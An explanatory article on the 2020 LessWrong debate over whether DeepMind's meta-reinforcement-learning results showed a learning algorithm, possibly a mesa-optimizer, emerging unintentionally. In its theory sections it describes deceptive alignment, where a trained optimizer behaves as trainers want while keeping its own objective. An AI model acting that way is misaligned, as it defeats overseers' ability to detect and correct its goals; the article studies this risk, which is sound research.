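# The 2020 debate over whether DeepMind's prefrontal meta-RL result showed learned optimizers emerging on their own

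## What was the 2020 debate about, and which ideas does it rest on?

In August 2020, members of LessWrong, a web forum with much discussion of the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about a result from the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind researchers had trained a neural network by trial and error on a long run of similar small tasks. When they then stopped changing the network and gave it a new task of the same kind, it still got better at the task as it went along. Adam Scholl, who worked in neither machine learning nor safety research, described this on the forum as one learning algorithm arising spontaneously inside another. He also took it as tentative evidence for "mesa-optimization", the possibility that training produces a system that itself pursues an objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that elementary theory predicts the result, and that it gives almost no reason to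 think the network was searching internally for good actions. The question mattered to people who fear that AI systems could acquire goals their makers did not choose. If such goals could arise unintentionally in a small network playing simple games, they might be hard to keep out of large networks.

### Reinforcement learning and networks with memory

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, explained the work in episode *#106* of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020) using the example of a box with two buttons. Each button has some probability of delivering an M&M when pressed, and the player knows neither probability. For an agent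 playing this game, the reward might be 1 when an M&M comes out and 0 otherwise.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. "Press left seven times out of ten" is a policy, though a poor one if the right-hand button gives more reward. "Stay with a button until it fails twice in a row, then switch" is another. This second rule never changes, but the agent's choices under it depend on what has happened so far, so the agent can do better late in the game than at the start.

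Botvinick's box is a small bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, an early DeepMind paper on the method, define a bandit task as a set of reward distributions, one for each option or "arm". Each press can earn a reward and also gives information about the arm, but the best press for earning a reward may not be the best for learning about the arms. Suppose the left arm has given a reward once in two presses and the right arm has failed on its only trial. A player who never presses right again may miss the better arm, but continuing to test both wastes presses on the worse one.

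The agents in the DeepMind work were neural networks. A network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, and training sets them. Its activations are the values the units take at a given moment, and they change as inputs arrive. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in at the next step, which gives it a memory of what came earlier.

A single memory unit is enough to see the difference. Let it follow the rule

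new value = w × old value + latest reward,

where w is a weight. Start the unit at 0 and feed in the rewards 1, 0, 1. With w = 1 the unit takes the values 1, 1 and 2, so it counts the sweets. With w = 0.5 it takes the values 1, 0.5 and 1.25, so older sweets fade. Training might move w from 0.5 to 1. If the experimenter then freezes w, meaning holds it constant, the unit's value still changes as further rewards come in. An agent with one such unit for each button could come to favor the button with the higher count, all with frozen weights.

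An episode is one run on one task, such as a hundred presses on a single box. At the start of each episode, Wang and colleagues draw a new task and reset the network's activations, so the agent starts each box with no memory of the last one. The weights carry over, and after thousands of boxes they may reflect what boxes in general are like. But once the weights are frozen, only the activations can store information about the current box.

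Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, means training a network with memory by reinforcement learning on many related tasks, so that it adapts to a new task without changing its weights. The outer algorithm is the reinforcement learning procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The inner algorithm is the procedure that the trained network carries out in its activations as it acts. Wang and colleagues describe the inner algorithm as a second reinforcement learning procedure, quite separate from the one that trained the network, and Scholl's post adopted that description.

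### Optimizers that training produces

Scholl's readers connected the inner algorithm with an idea that had been circulating for about a year. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had asked what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function". That function must be "explicitly represented within the system".

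A training procedure such as gradient descent, which improves a network's weights in many small steps, meets the definition because it searches over possible weights. So does a planning program that compares possible plans. A bottle cap doesn't meet it, because the cap itself does no searching, even though somebody searched through designs to find one that would keep water in the bottle. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and good performance alone doesn't show which algorithm that is. One player of the button game might work out the expected payoff of every plan and pick the best, while another stays with a button until it fails twice. Even if both made the same presses throughout, only the first would be an optimizer in this sense.

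Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below instead of one level above. A mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

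Meta-RL clearly fits half of this scheme, because its outer algorithm is a base optimizer. People disagreed about whether the inner algorithm is a mesa-optimizer, and the question was harder to settle because some used the word more strictly than others. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had noted in an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, that the 2019 definition leaves out control processes. The usual example is a thermostat, which steers a room toward a temperature without comparing alternatives.

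A mesa-objective comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training selects whatever objective produces good results on the training tasks, and several objectives may do that equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, and they lead to different behavior only when the agent meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective, while the separate outer alignment problem is choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

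Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author and then a research fellow at MIRI, described a variant of the maze on AXRP, an interview podcast about AI safety research. A green arrow marks the end of each training maze, but the later mazes are larger and have the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that gets lost in the later mazes is incompetent, while one that skillfully finds its way to the arrow has kept its ability but is using it for the wrong goal. In training, that second agent would have behaved the same as one heading for the exit. Hubinger defines optimizers by their internals because behavior in training cannot distinguish between such agents.

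*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a recent textbook, still explains inner alignment in these terms. It adds that the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning, since any flexible model trained by gradient descent could become a mesa-optimizer, including one that predicts the next word of a text. It also repeats the 2019 paper's analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more offspring, but people act for pleasure, love and curiosity, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues considered the analogy evocative but did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

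### Why easy emergence would have been alarming

In 2019 the case for mesa-optimizers was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected them mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed, and were certain that the systems of the time produced no dangerous ones. They worried that a future system might run a powerful search its programmers never intended, and take extreme actions to achieve the search's objective. They also worried that the objective might be wrong even when the programmers were content to have a search. The worst case they describe is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective has enough information about its training to behave as the trainers want while keeping its own objective.

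They also left open the possibility that developers could avoid having to solve the inner alignment problem by reliably preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. Evidence that mesa-optimizers arise easily in ordinary training, without anyone aiming for them, would count heavily against that possibility. It would also suggest that the problem concerns present systems, not just future ones. Demski saw some good news in this, because researchers who met the problem early might have time to develop countermeasures while misaligned systems were still only moderately capable.

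There was some theory behind the expectation that training might favor search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates, so that picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts, and it must spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

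(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To put illustrative numbers in, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of built-in search cost 50 bits to construct. With ten situations the total is 100 − 4x, so the best choice is no search at all. With a hundred it is 10 + 0.5x, and the best choice is to put the whole budget into search, which gives 20 bits per situation where pure tuning would give 10. Variety tips the balance.

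The model is a toy, as its inventors said, and it doesn't measure anything about real networks. They also thought that memory would help mesa-optimizers appear, because a network that can store intermediate results has longer to compute, and they named recurrent networks as a likely place to find them. Meta-RL matches these ideas only loosely. It uses a recurrent network and a great many tasks, so news of an algorithm emerging there understandably looked like a prediction coming true. But a box with two buttons has only two possible best answers, however many boxes the agent plays, which is quite different from a world where every situation calls for its own policy.

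### The participants and the order of events

Botvinick came to the subject from the study of the brain. According to *Matthew Botvinick*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Botvinick trained in medicine and then earned a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Botvinick took no part in the forum discussion, whose participants relied on the podcast interview and a 2018 paper that proposed meta-RL as an account of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

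Shah had firsthand knowledge of reinforcement learning. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, lists him as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In a later profile, Shah describes writing summaries of recent research for the Alignment Newsletter and working on DeepMind's technical safety team. Hubinger, whose definition was at issue, agreed with Shah on the main point, that the result was not evidence about the network's internal structure. Nevan Wichers and the independent writer Gwern argued about what the network might be computing. Wichers suggested that a very simple rule could account for its play, and Gwern held that such networks learn something considerably richer.

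The main events fell within two months of 2020:

- 3 July: The Lex Fridman Podcast released the interview with Botvinick.
- 12 August: Scholl posted notes on the interview and the 2018 paper to LessWrong.
- 16 August: The forum's moderators curated the post, which is their way of recommending it to readers.
- 18 August: Demski published "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control", which at first treated the result as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. Demski later revised this to a small amount of evidence.
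- 19 August: Shah criticized Scholl's post and its reception, reusing much of a comment written in reply to Demski.
- Up to 24 August: Scholl, Hubinger and others replied. Scholl asked whether Shah's objections could really be so basic, given that experienced researchers had reported surprise at the result.
- November: The discussion briefly resumed.

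## What did DeepMind's experiments do, and what did they find?

The result the forum argued about comes from two papers by overlapping teams at DeepMind. In 2016 Wang and colleagues introduced the training method and tried it on bandit problems and a few harder tasks. In a 2018 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five co-authors used the same method to support a theory of how the brain learns from reward. The earlier paper compares the trained networks with other learning methods more fully.

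### How the network works and how the researchers trained it

For the bandit tasks, the network had only 48 memory units. At each step it received its previous action, the reward that followed and the number of the current trial. Other tasks added an observation, such as a picture on a screen. The network combined these inputs with its activations from the step before to produce a probability for each action and a value estimate. The program drew the next action at random according to these probabilities. The value estimate was a single number predicting how much reward was still to come.

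The units were LSTMs, short for "long short-term memory". The memory unit in the earlier example multiplies its old value by the same weight w at every step. An LSTM unit recalculates its multiplier at each step from the latest inputs and the activity of the other units, and it also calculates how much new information to let in. A network of LSTM units can therefore keep information about old rewards in one episode and discard it quickly in another, with the same frozen weights.

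Wang and colleagues define the agent's choice as a function of everything that has happened so far in the episode. If x stands for an observation, a for an action and r for a reward, the history at step t is

H_t = (x₀, a₀, r₀, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, x_t),

and the policy is a set of probabilities π_θ(a_t | H_t), where θ stands for the network's weights. Freezing the weights fixes the function π_θ but not H_t, which gets longer with every press. The network has no room to store the history in full, and its activations have to carry whatever parts of it matter.

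The outer algorithm was a standard one called advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the output that gives the action probabilities and the "critic" is the value estimate. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's prediction:

δ_t = R_t − V_t.

Here V_t is the critic's prediction and R_t is the sum of the later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less. Suppose the critic predicted 5 and R_t came to 5.8. Then δ is 0.8, and the algorithm changes the weights so that the same action becomes more likely in similar circumstances. If R_t had come to 4, δ would be −1 and the action would become less likely. The algorithm also moves the critic's prediction toward R_t. It gives a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent doesn't settle on one button too early in training. All of this is model-free learning,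 because it uses a record of which actions were rewarded and no model of how the boxes work.

For the bandit tasks, the algorithm also calculated how each weight had affected the activations over a whole 100-step episode. Training could therefore improve what the network remembered from trial 3 if that helped on trial 60. Training continued for thousands of episodes, each with a new task and a cleared memory, before the researchers froze the weights for the test.

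### Two-armed bandits

In the first 2016 test, each box had two arms. Wang and colleagues drew each arm's reward probability independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The network trained on 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each, or two million presses in total. The researchers then froze its weights and ran 300 new episodes.

They scored the play by cumulative regret, the expected reward that a player loses by pressing the worse arm:

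R_T = Σ (μ* − μ_{a_t}), summed over trials t = 1 to T.

Here μ* is the reward probability of the better arm and μ_{a_t} is that of the arm the player pressed on trial t. With arms of 0.25 and 0.75, each press on the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. A player who presses it six times in a hundred trials has a regret of 3, while one who presses at random has a regret of about 25. A lucky payout from the worse arm doesn't lower regret, because regret is calculated from the arms' reward probabilities, not the rewards the player receives.

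The researchers compared the network with three methods that mathematicians had designed for bandit problems. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward probability for each arm from its current beliefs and presses the arm with the highest draw. UCB, for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each arm's average reward that is larger for arms with fewer presses. In one common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n) for an arm with n presses by trial t. If, after ten trials, the left arm has been rewarded on six of eight presses and the right arm on one of two, the left scores 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51 and the right scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so UCB presses the right arm next. The Gittins method presses the arm with the highest index, which is the highest price per press that a rational player would pay to play that arm with the freedom to stop.

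Averaged over the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, the trained network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, and higher regret than Gittins. Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier mistake in the field by describing the Gittins method as optimal for a game of fixed length, which would make its average regret the lowest possible. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that the guarantee holds in general only when each later reward counts for a constant fraction less than the one before, and that it fails for a fixed number of equally weighted presses. Gittins still performs very well in such games, but the difference between its regret and the network's doesn't exactly measure how far the network was from optimal play.

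A second team got similar results at almost the same time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, working at Berkeley and OpenAI, used a different recurrent network and a different outer algorithm. They measured total reward, so higher is better, and averaged it over 1,000 bandit problems:

| Arms and presses | Random | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
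| 5 arms, 10 presses | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 presses | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 presses | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the short games, the network does about as well as the best designed methods. In the longest game with the most arms, it does much worse than Gittins and UCB. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the presses of the Gittins method, and it then performed as well as Gittins. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, so the shortfall came from the outer algorithm.

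The 2018 paper examines how the network plays individual problems. When the two arms have reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the network tries both and soon settles on the better one. It takes longer to settle when the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers also plotted the network's activations over an episode, reduced to two dimensions. The activations drift toward one end of the plot as evidence builds up for the left arm, and toward the other end as it builds up for the right. On harder problems they sometimes move in the wrong direction at first, then turn back when later rewards contradict the early ones. The network's weights are frozen during these episodes, so the learning takes place through these changes in activation.

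### Training on related arms

The networks did even better when the arms' reward probabilities followed a pattern they could exploit. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the two arms so that their reward probabilities always added up to 1. In the version they called medium, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and only the position of the better arm varied from episode to episode.

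A player who knows that the two arms are linked can stop testing sooner. In the medium game, if the player presses left and gets nothing, the chance that the right arm is better rises from 50 to 75 percent, and a second failure on the left raises it to 90 percent. With independent arms, the same two failures raise it only to 67 and then 75 percent, because the right arm might be poor as well.

The networks learned this from training. On linked problems, networks trained on linked arms had lower regret than networks trained on independent arms, and their regret was close to that of the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues showed the effect again in 2018 by testing both kinds of network on the same problem, with reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 for the two arms. The network trained on linked arms found the better arm faster.

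Networks trained on linked arms, however, did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms, presumably because they still treated a failure on one arm as evidence that the other was better. The learned strategy did carry over to some problems outside its training. Networks trained on the medium game did at least as well on a hard version, with reward probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, as networks trained on the hard version. But the hard-trained networks did relatively poorly on the easier linked games.

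Another 2016 experiment tested whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. Each episode allowed five presses on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms, a different one each episode, paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid 1 or less, but the amount identified the arm that paid 5. On the first press, the eleventh arm is worth 0.55 on average and any other is worth 1.4, so a player who always takes the best immediate bet will never press it. Trying the ten arms one after another earns about 11 over the five presses. Pressing the eleventh arm once and then the arm it identifies for the other four earns about 20.5, and the trained network did this. Thompson sampling and UCB can't use the clue. However, the eleventh arm was in the same place in every episode, so a fixed two-step rule is enough to play perfectly, and the network could succeed without working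 out the value of information for itself.

### The theory about dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

By 2018 neuroscientists had a standard account of how animals learn from reward. Brief changes in the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The δ in the actor-critic algorithm is the same kind of quantity. In this account, the dopamine signal alters the connections between neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, so that rewarded actions become more likely.

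Findings from the prefrontal cortex were hard to reconcile with this account. Activity there also reflects recent actions and rewards and the values of the options, which together look like the parts of a complete reinforcement learning system. The brain seemed to have two such systems, one that worked by changing connections and another that worked by changing activity, and it was unclear how they were related.

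Wang and colleagues proposed that the first system trains the second. Their theory starts from three assumptions, each with earlier research behind it:

- The prefrontal cortex, together with the deeper areas it connects to, forms a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards.
- Dopamine drives model-free learning that adjusts the connections in this network.
- Animals face series of related tasks, not one task in isolation.

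According to the theory, under these conditions dopamine slowly shapes the prefrontal network over many tasks, until the network's own activity can do the fast learning within each new task. In the simulations, the LSTM network represents the prefrontal cortex and its connected areas, and the actor-critic training represents dopamine. The researchers ran six simulations, each based on published experiments with animals or people. In one, they tested for behavior that looks like planning, and in another, they imitated an experiment that blocked or triggered dopamine release in rats. In the other four, they examined how the trained network learns.

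### Choices and values in monkeys

Simulation 1 copied a task in which monkeys chose between two targets on a screen for a chance of juice. The longer a monkey left a target alone, the more likely that target was to pay:

p(a) = 1 − (1 − p₀(a))^(n(a)+1),

where p₀(a) is the target's basic probability and n(a) is the number of trials since the monkey last chose it. Take basic probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. After four trials without a visit, the poorer target pays with probability 0.41, slightly more than the richer one pays straight after a visit. The best policy is therefore to choose the richer target most of the time and look in on the other now and then. Monkeys do roughly this, dividing their choices in proportion to what each target has been paying.

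After about 15,000 training episodes, the network did the same with its weights frozen, including on reward probabilities it had not trained on. The researchers then looked for units whose activity varied with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, or the value of the options. They found all four kinds, and an earlier study had found neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex that encode the same variables.

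Part of the resemblance follows from how the researchers built the network. They fed it the last action and reward directly and trained it to output a value estimate, so it is unsurprising that some units carried this information. The closer match in behavior is more informative, because nobody programmed the network to divide its choices as monkeys do.

### Learning faster when the world changes faster

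Simulation 2 is the clearest case of an inner algorithm that behaves differently from the outer one. It concerns the learning rate, which sets how far a learner moves its estimate after each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

If the old estimate is 0.5 and the reward is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55 and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. A low rate is better when the reward probabilities are stable, because it averages out luck, but when they keep changing, old outcomes soon stop being relevant and a higher rate is better.

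People adjust their learning rates this way too. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues had 18 volunteers choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In the stable phase, blue was correct 75 percent of the time for 120 trials. In the volatile phase, the better color was correct 80 percent of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers' choices implied a higher learning rate in the volatile phase. In a second experiment, the researchers scanned volunteers' brains and found that activity in one region, the anterior cingulate cortex, followed the estimated volatility as people saw each outcome.

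Wang and colleagues trained networks for 40,000 episodes on a similar game, with stable and volatile stretches, and then tested them with frozen weights. The networks also learned faster in the volatile stretches. Their fitted learning rates appear on a scale from roughly 0.1 to 0.6, and even the bottom of that scale is 2,000 times the outer algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005.

The two rates in that ratio measure different things. The outer rate scales the changes to the network's weights. The inner rate comes from fitting the formula above to the network's choices, ten trials at a time, and describes how strongly recent outcomes swayed those choices. The rates share no common unit, so the ratio doesn't show that the network learned thousands of times faster than its training algorithm. In an earlier, 2016 version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues also found signs that the network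 wasn't following this formula exactly. The stronger evidence for a distinct inner algorithm is that the inner rate rose and fell with the game's volatility while the network's weights stayed fixed.

Inside the networks, the activity of 37 percent of the units, about 18 of the 48, changed reliably with the true volatility of the game. When the researchers artificially lowered the activity of the two units that tracked volatility most strongly, the network's learning rate dropped. So these units helped set how fast the network learned.

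### Inferred values and learning to learn

In simulation 3, after a trial in which one cue had started or stopped leading to reward, the network's prediction error for the other cue also changed, before the network had any new experience with that cue. Dopamine signals in monkeys had shown the same pattern.

Simulation 5 reproduced an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. Each monkey chose between the same two objects six times, with their left and right positions shuffled, before Harlow introduced a new pair. At first the monkeys needed several tries to settle on the right object, but after about 300 pairs they needed only one. If their first choice revealed food, they stayed with that object. Otherwise, they switched to the other one for the remaining tries. Harlow called this "learning to learn".

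The DeepMind version put two photographs on a simulated screen, and the network chose one by turning its view toward it. The reward was 1 for the right photograph and −1 for the wrong one. This network was larger, with 256 memory units and an additional network for processing images. For the test, the researchers used 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training. Of the 50 networks they trained, 14 succeeded. These 14 guessed on the first trial of each episode and were nearly always right from the second trial on.

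Because the photographs were new, the network can't have stored the answers in its weights. It had to connect an unfamiliar picture with a reward after seeing the outcome once, and keep that connection in its activations while the pictures changed places. The researchers also ruled out one shortcut by showing that the network did just as well when trained on a variant in which the wrong photograph was new on every trial. The rule, however, was the same in every episode, and the network practiced it for about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the game, or some three million in all. Much of the early training went into learning to see and aim, which a monkey can already do. But even after networks had begun to beat chance, they typically needed thousands more episodes to reach their best. Their learning curves are shaped like those of Harlow's monkeys, but the networks needed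 much more experience.

### What the simulations can tell us about brains

All the new measurements in the 2018 paper are of artificial networks. Its reporting summary includes the statement "Only computer simulations are presented." The data on monkeys, rats and people came from earlier experiments by other teams, and the DeepMind researchers aimed to reproduce the general patterns in those data, not the exact numbers.

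The simulations show that the theory's three assumptions (a model-free algorithm, a recurrent network and a series of related tasks) are enough to produce fast learning with frozen weights. This happened repeatedly, in quite different games. The theory is therefore a possible explanation of the animal data, but the simulations don't establish that brains work this way, since a different mechanism could produce the same choices and similar patterns of activity.

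DeepMind's summary for general readers was less careful about this. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a post with the same title as the paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) wrote that the frozen-weight results show that dopamine-like reward does more than adjust weights, because it also carries information about the structure of the task. That is true of the simulations by design, because the researchers gave the network its rewards as an input. Without that input, it played bandits at chance level. Whether dopamine supplies the prefrontal cortex with such information is a separate question about biology.

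The paper presents the theory as a proposal and describes experiments that could count against it. If dopamine trains the prefrontal network, disrupting dopamine signals while an animal is first learning a family of tasks should prevent the animal from developing behavior that depends on the tasks' structure. If the prefrontal network supplies the predictions behind the dopamine signal, disabling the prefrontal cortex should remove the signs of that structure from the signal.

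## Was the inner algorithm spontaneous, or was it trained for on purpose?

The theory about the prefrontal cortex grew out of earlier AI work in Botvinick's group. About an hour into the interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Botvinick said that work began when the group was training recurrent networks on series of related tasks and gradually realized that the networks were learning through their activations alone. He recalled that this "seemed almost magical to us", as if a second learning algorithm had appeared from nowhere.

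Botvinick set this apart from other forms of meta-learning, in which somebody wants one algorithm to improve another and engineers a way to do it. Here, according to Botvinick, three conditions are enough:

- The system has a memory, which need not be a recurrent network.
- Reinforcement learning shapes how the system uses that memory.
- The system trains on a series of tasks that share some structure.

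Botvinick said that when all three conditions hold, "you can't avoid this happening". He also thought ordinary life meets the third condition, because people never do quite the same thing two days in a row, but most of what they do resembles something they did before.

In the post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Scholl concluded from this that the researchers "weren't trying to design a meta-learning algorithm" and that the result had apparently surprised them. Scholl also took Botvinick to mean that such algorithms are a strong attractor, meaning that many different training setups would produce one. This was the alarming part for readers worried about mesa-optimization, because deciding not to build a second learner would then not prevent one from emerging.

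### What the 2016 papers set out to do

The researchers' own publications suggest that they intended the network to learn an inner algorithm. In 2016, Wang and colleagues noted that deep reinforcement learning needs an enormous amount of training data, while people pick up new tasks quickly. To address this, they proposed training a recurrent network so that it "comes to implement its own, free-standing RL procedure". They also predicted some of what they found. Before reporting the test based on Harlow's monkeys, they wrote that they had expected the network to learn each new pair of pictures from a single trial.

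The method extended one that Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell had published in 2001, in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*. They trained a recurrent network on a series of related prediction problems. In each problem, the network had to predict y from x, and at every step it also received the correct answer to the previous step. Suppose every problem has the form y = ax, with a different hidden a each time. The network gets x = 2 and can only guess. At the next step it gets x = 5, along with the correct answer to the previous step, 6. A network that has adapted to this family of problems can now answer 15, because a must be 3. It can do this with frozen weights because the value of a is in its activations.

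Cotter and Conwell had published *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* even earlier, in 1990. Thirty years later, a reader of Scholl's post called learning with frozen weights "crazy". Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning. Hochreiter's networks received the right answer after each step, while the DeepMind networks received only the action they had taken and the reward it had brought, so they also had to choose which actions to try.

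The Berkeley and OpenAI team whose bandit scores appear above published their paper the same month, November 2016, and were even more explicit. Duan and colleagues wrote that they "view the learning process of the agent itself as an objective". They called their method RL² because it uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. They had the network play the same task for several rounds in a row, kept its memory between rounds, and cleared it only when the task changed. They trained the network to maximize its total reward across all the rounds.

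In one of their tests, the network had to find a target in a randomly generated maze, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.04 for every time step. A network that finds the target after 20 steps in the first round scores 0.2. If it remembers the way, it might need only 10 steps in the second round and score 0.6, but if it remembers nothing, it would score about 0.2 again. Training on the total score across rounds therefore favors networks that explore early and remember what they found, even though no part of the reward is for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that the need to explore quickly in RL² is implicit in the objective of maximizing reward over several rounds.

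Replying to Shah, Scholl quoted this paper's description of a network that can learn in its own hidden activations, as a sign that experts at a second organization saw the result in the same way. The quotation is reasonable support for calling the process learning, but it doesn't support the idea that nobody had aimed for it, since Duan and colleagues state that aim in the same paragraph.

### Was the first observation an accident?

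The DeepMind group designed the published experiments deliberately, but that doesn't settle how it first came across the effect. Researchers write their introductions after they have results, so the group may have stumbled on the effect, worked out what it was, found the earlier literature and only then designed the experiments in the paper. Botvinick's story fits that sequence, but it would also fit if the group had tried something on purpose and been astonished by how well it worked.

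Later descriptions by members of the group mostly treat meta-RL as a technique. In a talk announced in *Neuroscience Seminar*, Kurth-Nelson (2017), co-first author of the 2018 paper, called it a simple way of learning a reinforcement learning algorithm. In DeepMind's 2018 summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues describe the AI work as "recreating" a structure that psychologists believe people have. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report whose many co-authors include Botvinick, reviews the approach as a tool for building agents that adapt quickly. These descriptions all date from after 2016, so they can't show what anyone expected of the first networks.

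A paper that Botvinick mentioned in the interview provides better evidence. *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, by Santoro, Botvinick and others, came out earlier in 2016 and extended Hochreiter's method to networks with a separate memory store. At least one senior member of the group therefore knew, before the reinforcement learning paper appeared, that a trained network could learn with frozen weights, so a complete surprise seems less likely.

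Botvinick also misremembered that earlier paper slightly. On the podcast, Botvinick described its memory as shaped by reinforcement learning and called it "the same exact story". But Wang and colleagues list the paper among the studies that dealt only with supervised learning, in which the network trains on correct answers. Scholl's notes repeated the mistake and presented the separate memory store as another version of meta-RL. The mistake is small, and it came in an unscripted conversation about work from four years before, but it is a reason not to rely much on the interview's account of who expected what, and when.

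The best-documented candidate for accidental meta-learning comes from a different DeepMind project, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), in which Mirowski and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a maze. In one version the maze stayed the same, but the goal moved every episode. The trained agent needed about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and only about 30 for each return visit. A network without memory showed no such improvement. Mirowski and colleagues did not call this meta-learning, but Wang and colleagues later did, and argued that other navigation agents trained this way had almost certainly learned to learn too.

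Two of Mirowski's co-authors, Hubert Soyer and Dharshan Kumaran, also worked on the 2016 meta-RL paper. The surprise Botvinick remembered may have begun with agents like these, but this is a guess. The published papers can't settle the question, though early notes or accounts from the people who ran the first networks could.

### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "spontaneous", which could mean that nobody wrote the inner algorithm, that nobody intended it, or that ordinary training is enough to produce it.

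The researchers programmed the tasks, the network and the outer algorithm, but they did not write the inner algorithm, which determines when to give up on a button. Wang and colleagues mean this when they write that their key result emerges naturally and was not "specially engineered". The same is true of nearly everything that neural networks learn. Nobody writes the rule a network uses to tell cats from dogs, but few people would call it spontaneous when a network trained to do that succeeds.

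The claim that nobody intended the inner algorithm is false for the 2016 and 2018 experiments and for RL². Whether it is true of the group's first observation remains open. It is partly true of the maze agents. Their designers wanted agents that could get back to a goal in a new place, which requires picking up information during the episode, but they didn't think of this behavior as a learning algorithm. Other developers could easily do the same, and that possibility matters more for safety than what Botvinick's group expected in 2016.

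Whether ordinary training is enough depends on how much one counts as training. The outer algorithms were ordinary, and neither DeepMind's nor the one that Duan and colleagues used contains a term that rewards learning. But the researchers also made a number of choices that invited the result:

- They drew a new task for every episode, so that no fixed choice of button could do well.
- They cleared the network's memory between tasks but never in the middle of one.
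- They fed the last action and the last reward back into the network. In the test with eleven arms, they gave each possible reward its own input to make learning easier.
- In five of their six new experiments, DeepMind's researchers let the outer algorithm trace the effects of memory over exactly one episode, whether that lasted 5 steps or 150.
- In the bandit tests, they began with a large bonus for varied play and reduced it to zero over the course of training.
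- In the Harlow test, they paid the network 0.2 for looking at a cross in the middle of the screen before each choice, which helped it learn to aim.

Several of these are routine in reinforcement learning, and none of them specifies how the network should learn. Together they describe a setup in which the network earns more reward by learning within the episode. There would be little reason to use this setup to train an agent on one unchanging game, but someone training a household robot to work in many different homes might arrive at much the same setup without having heard of meta-learning.

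### What happened without the reward input

The reward input was essential. Wang and colleagues found that without it, the network played at chance level on every bandit task, even the easiest. The outer algorithm was still using the rewards to adjust the weights, but the network did not receive them as input.

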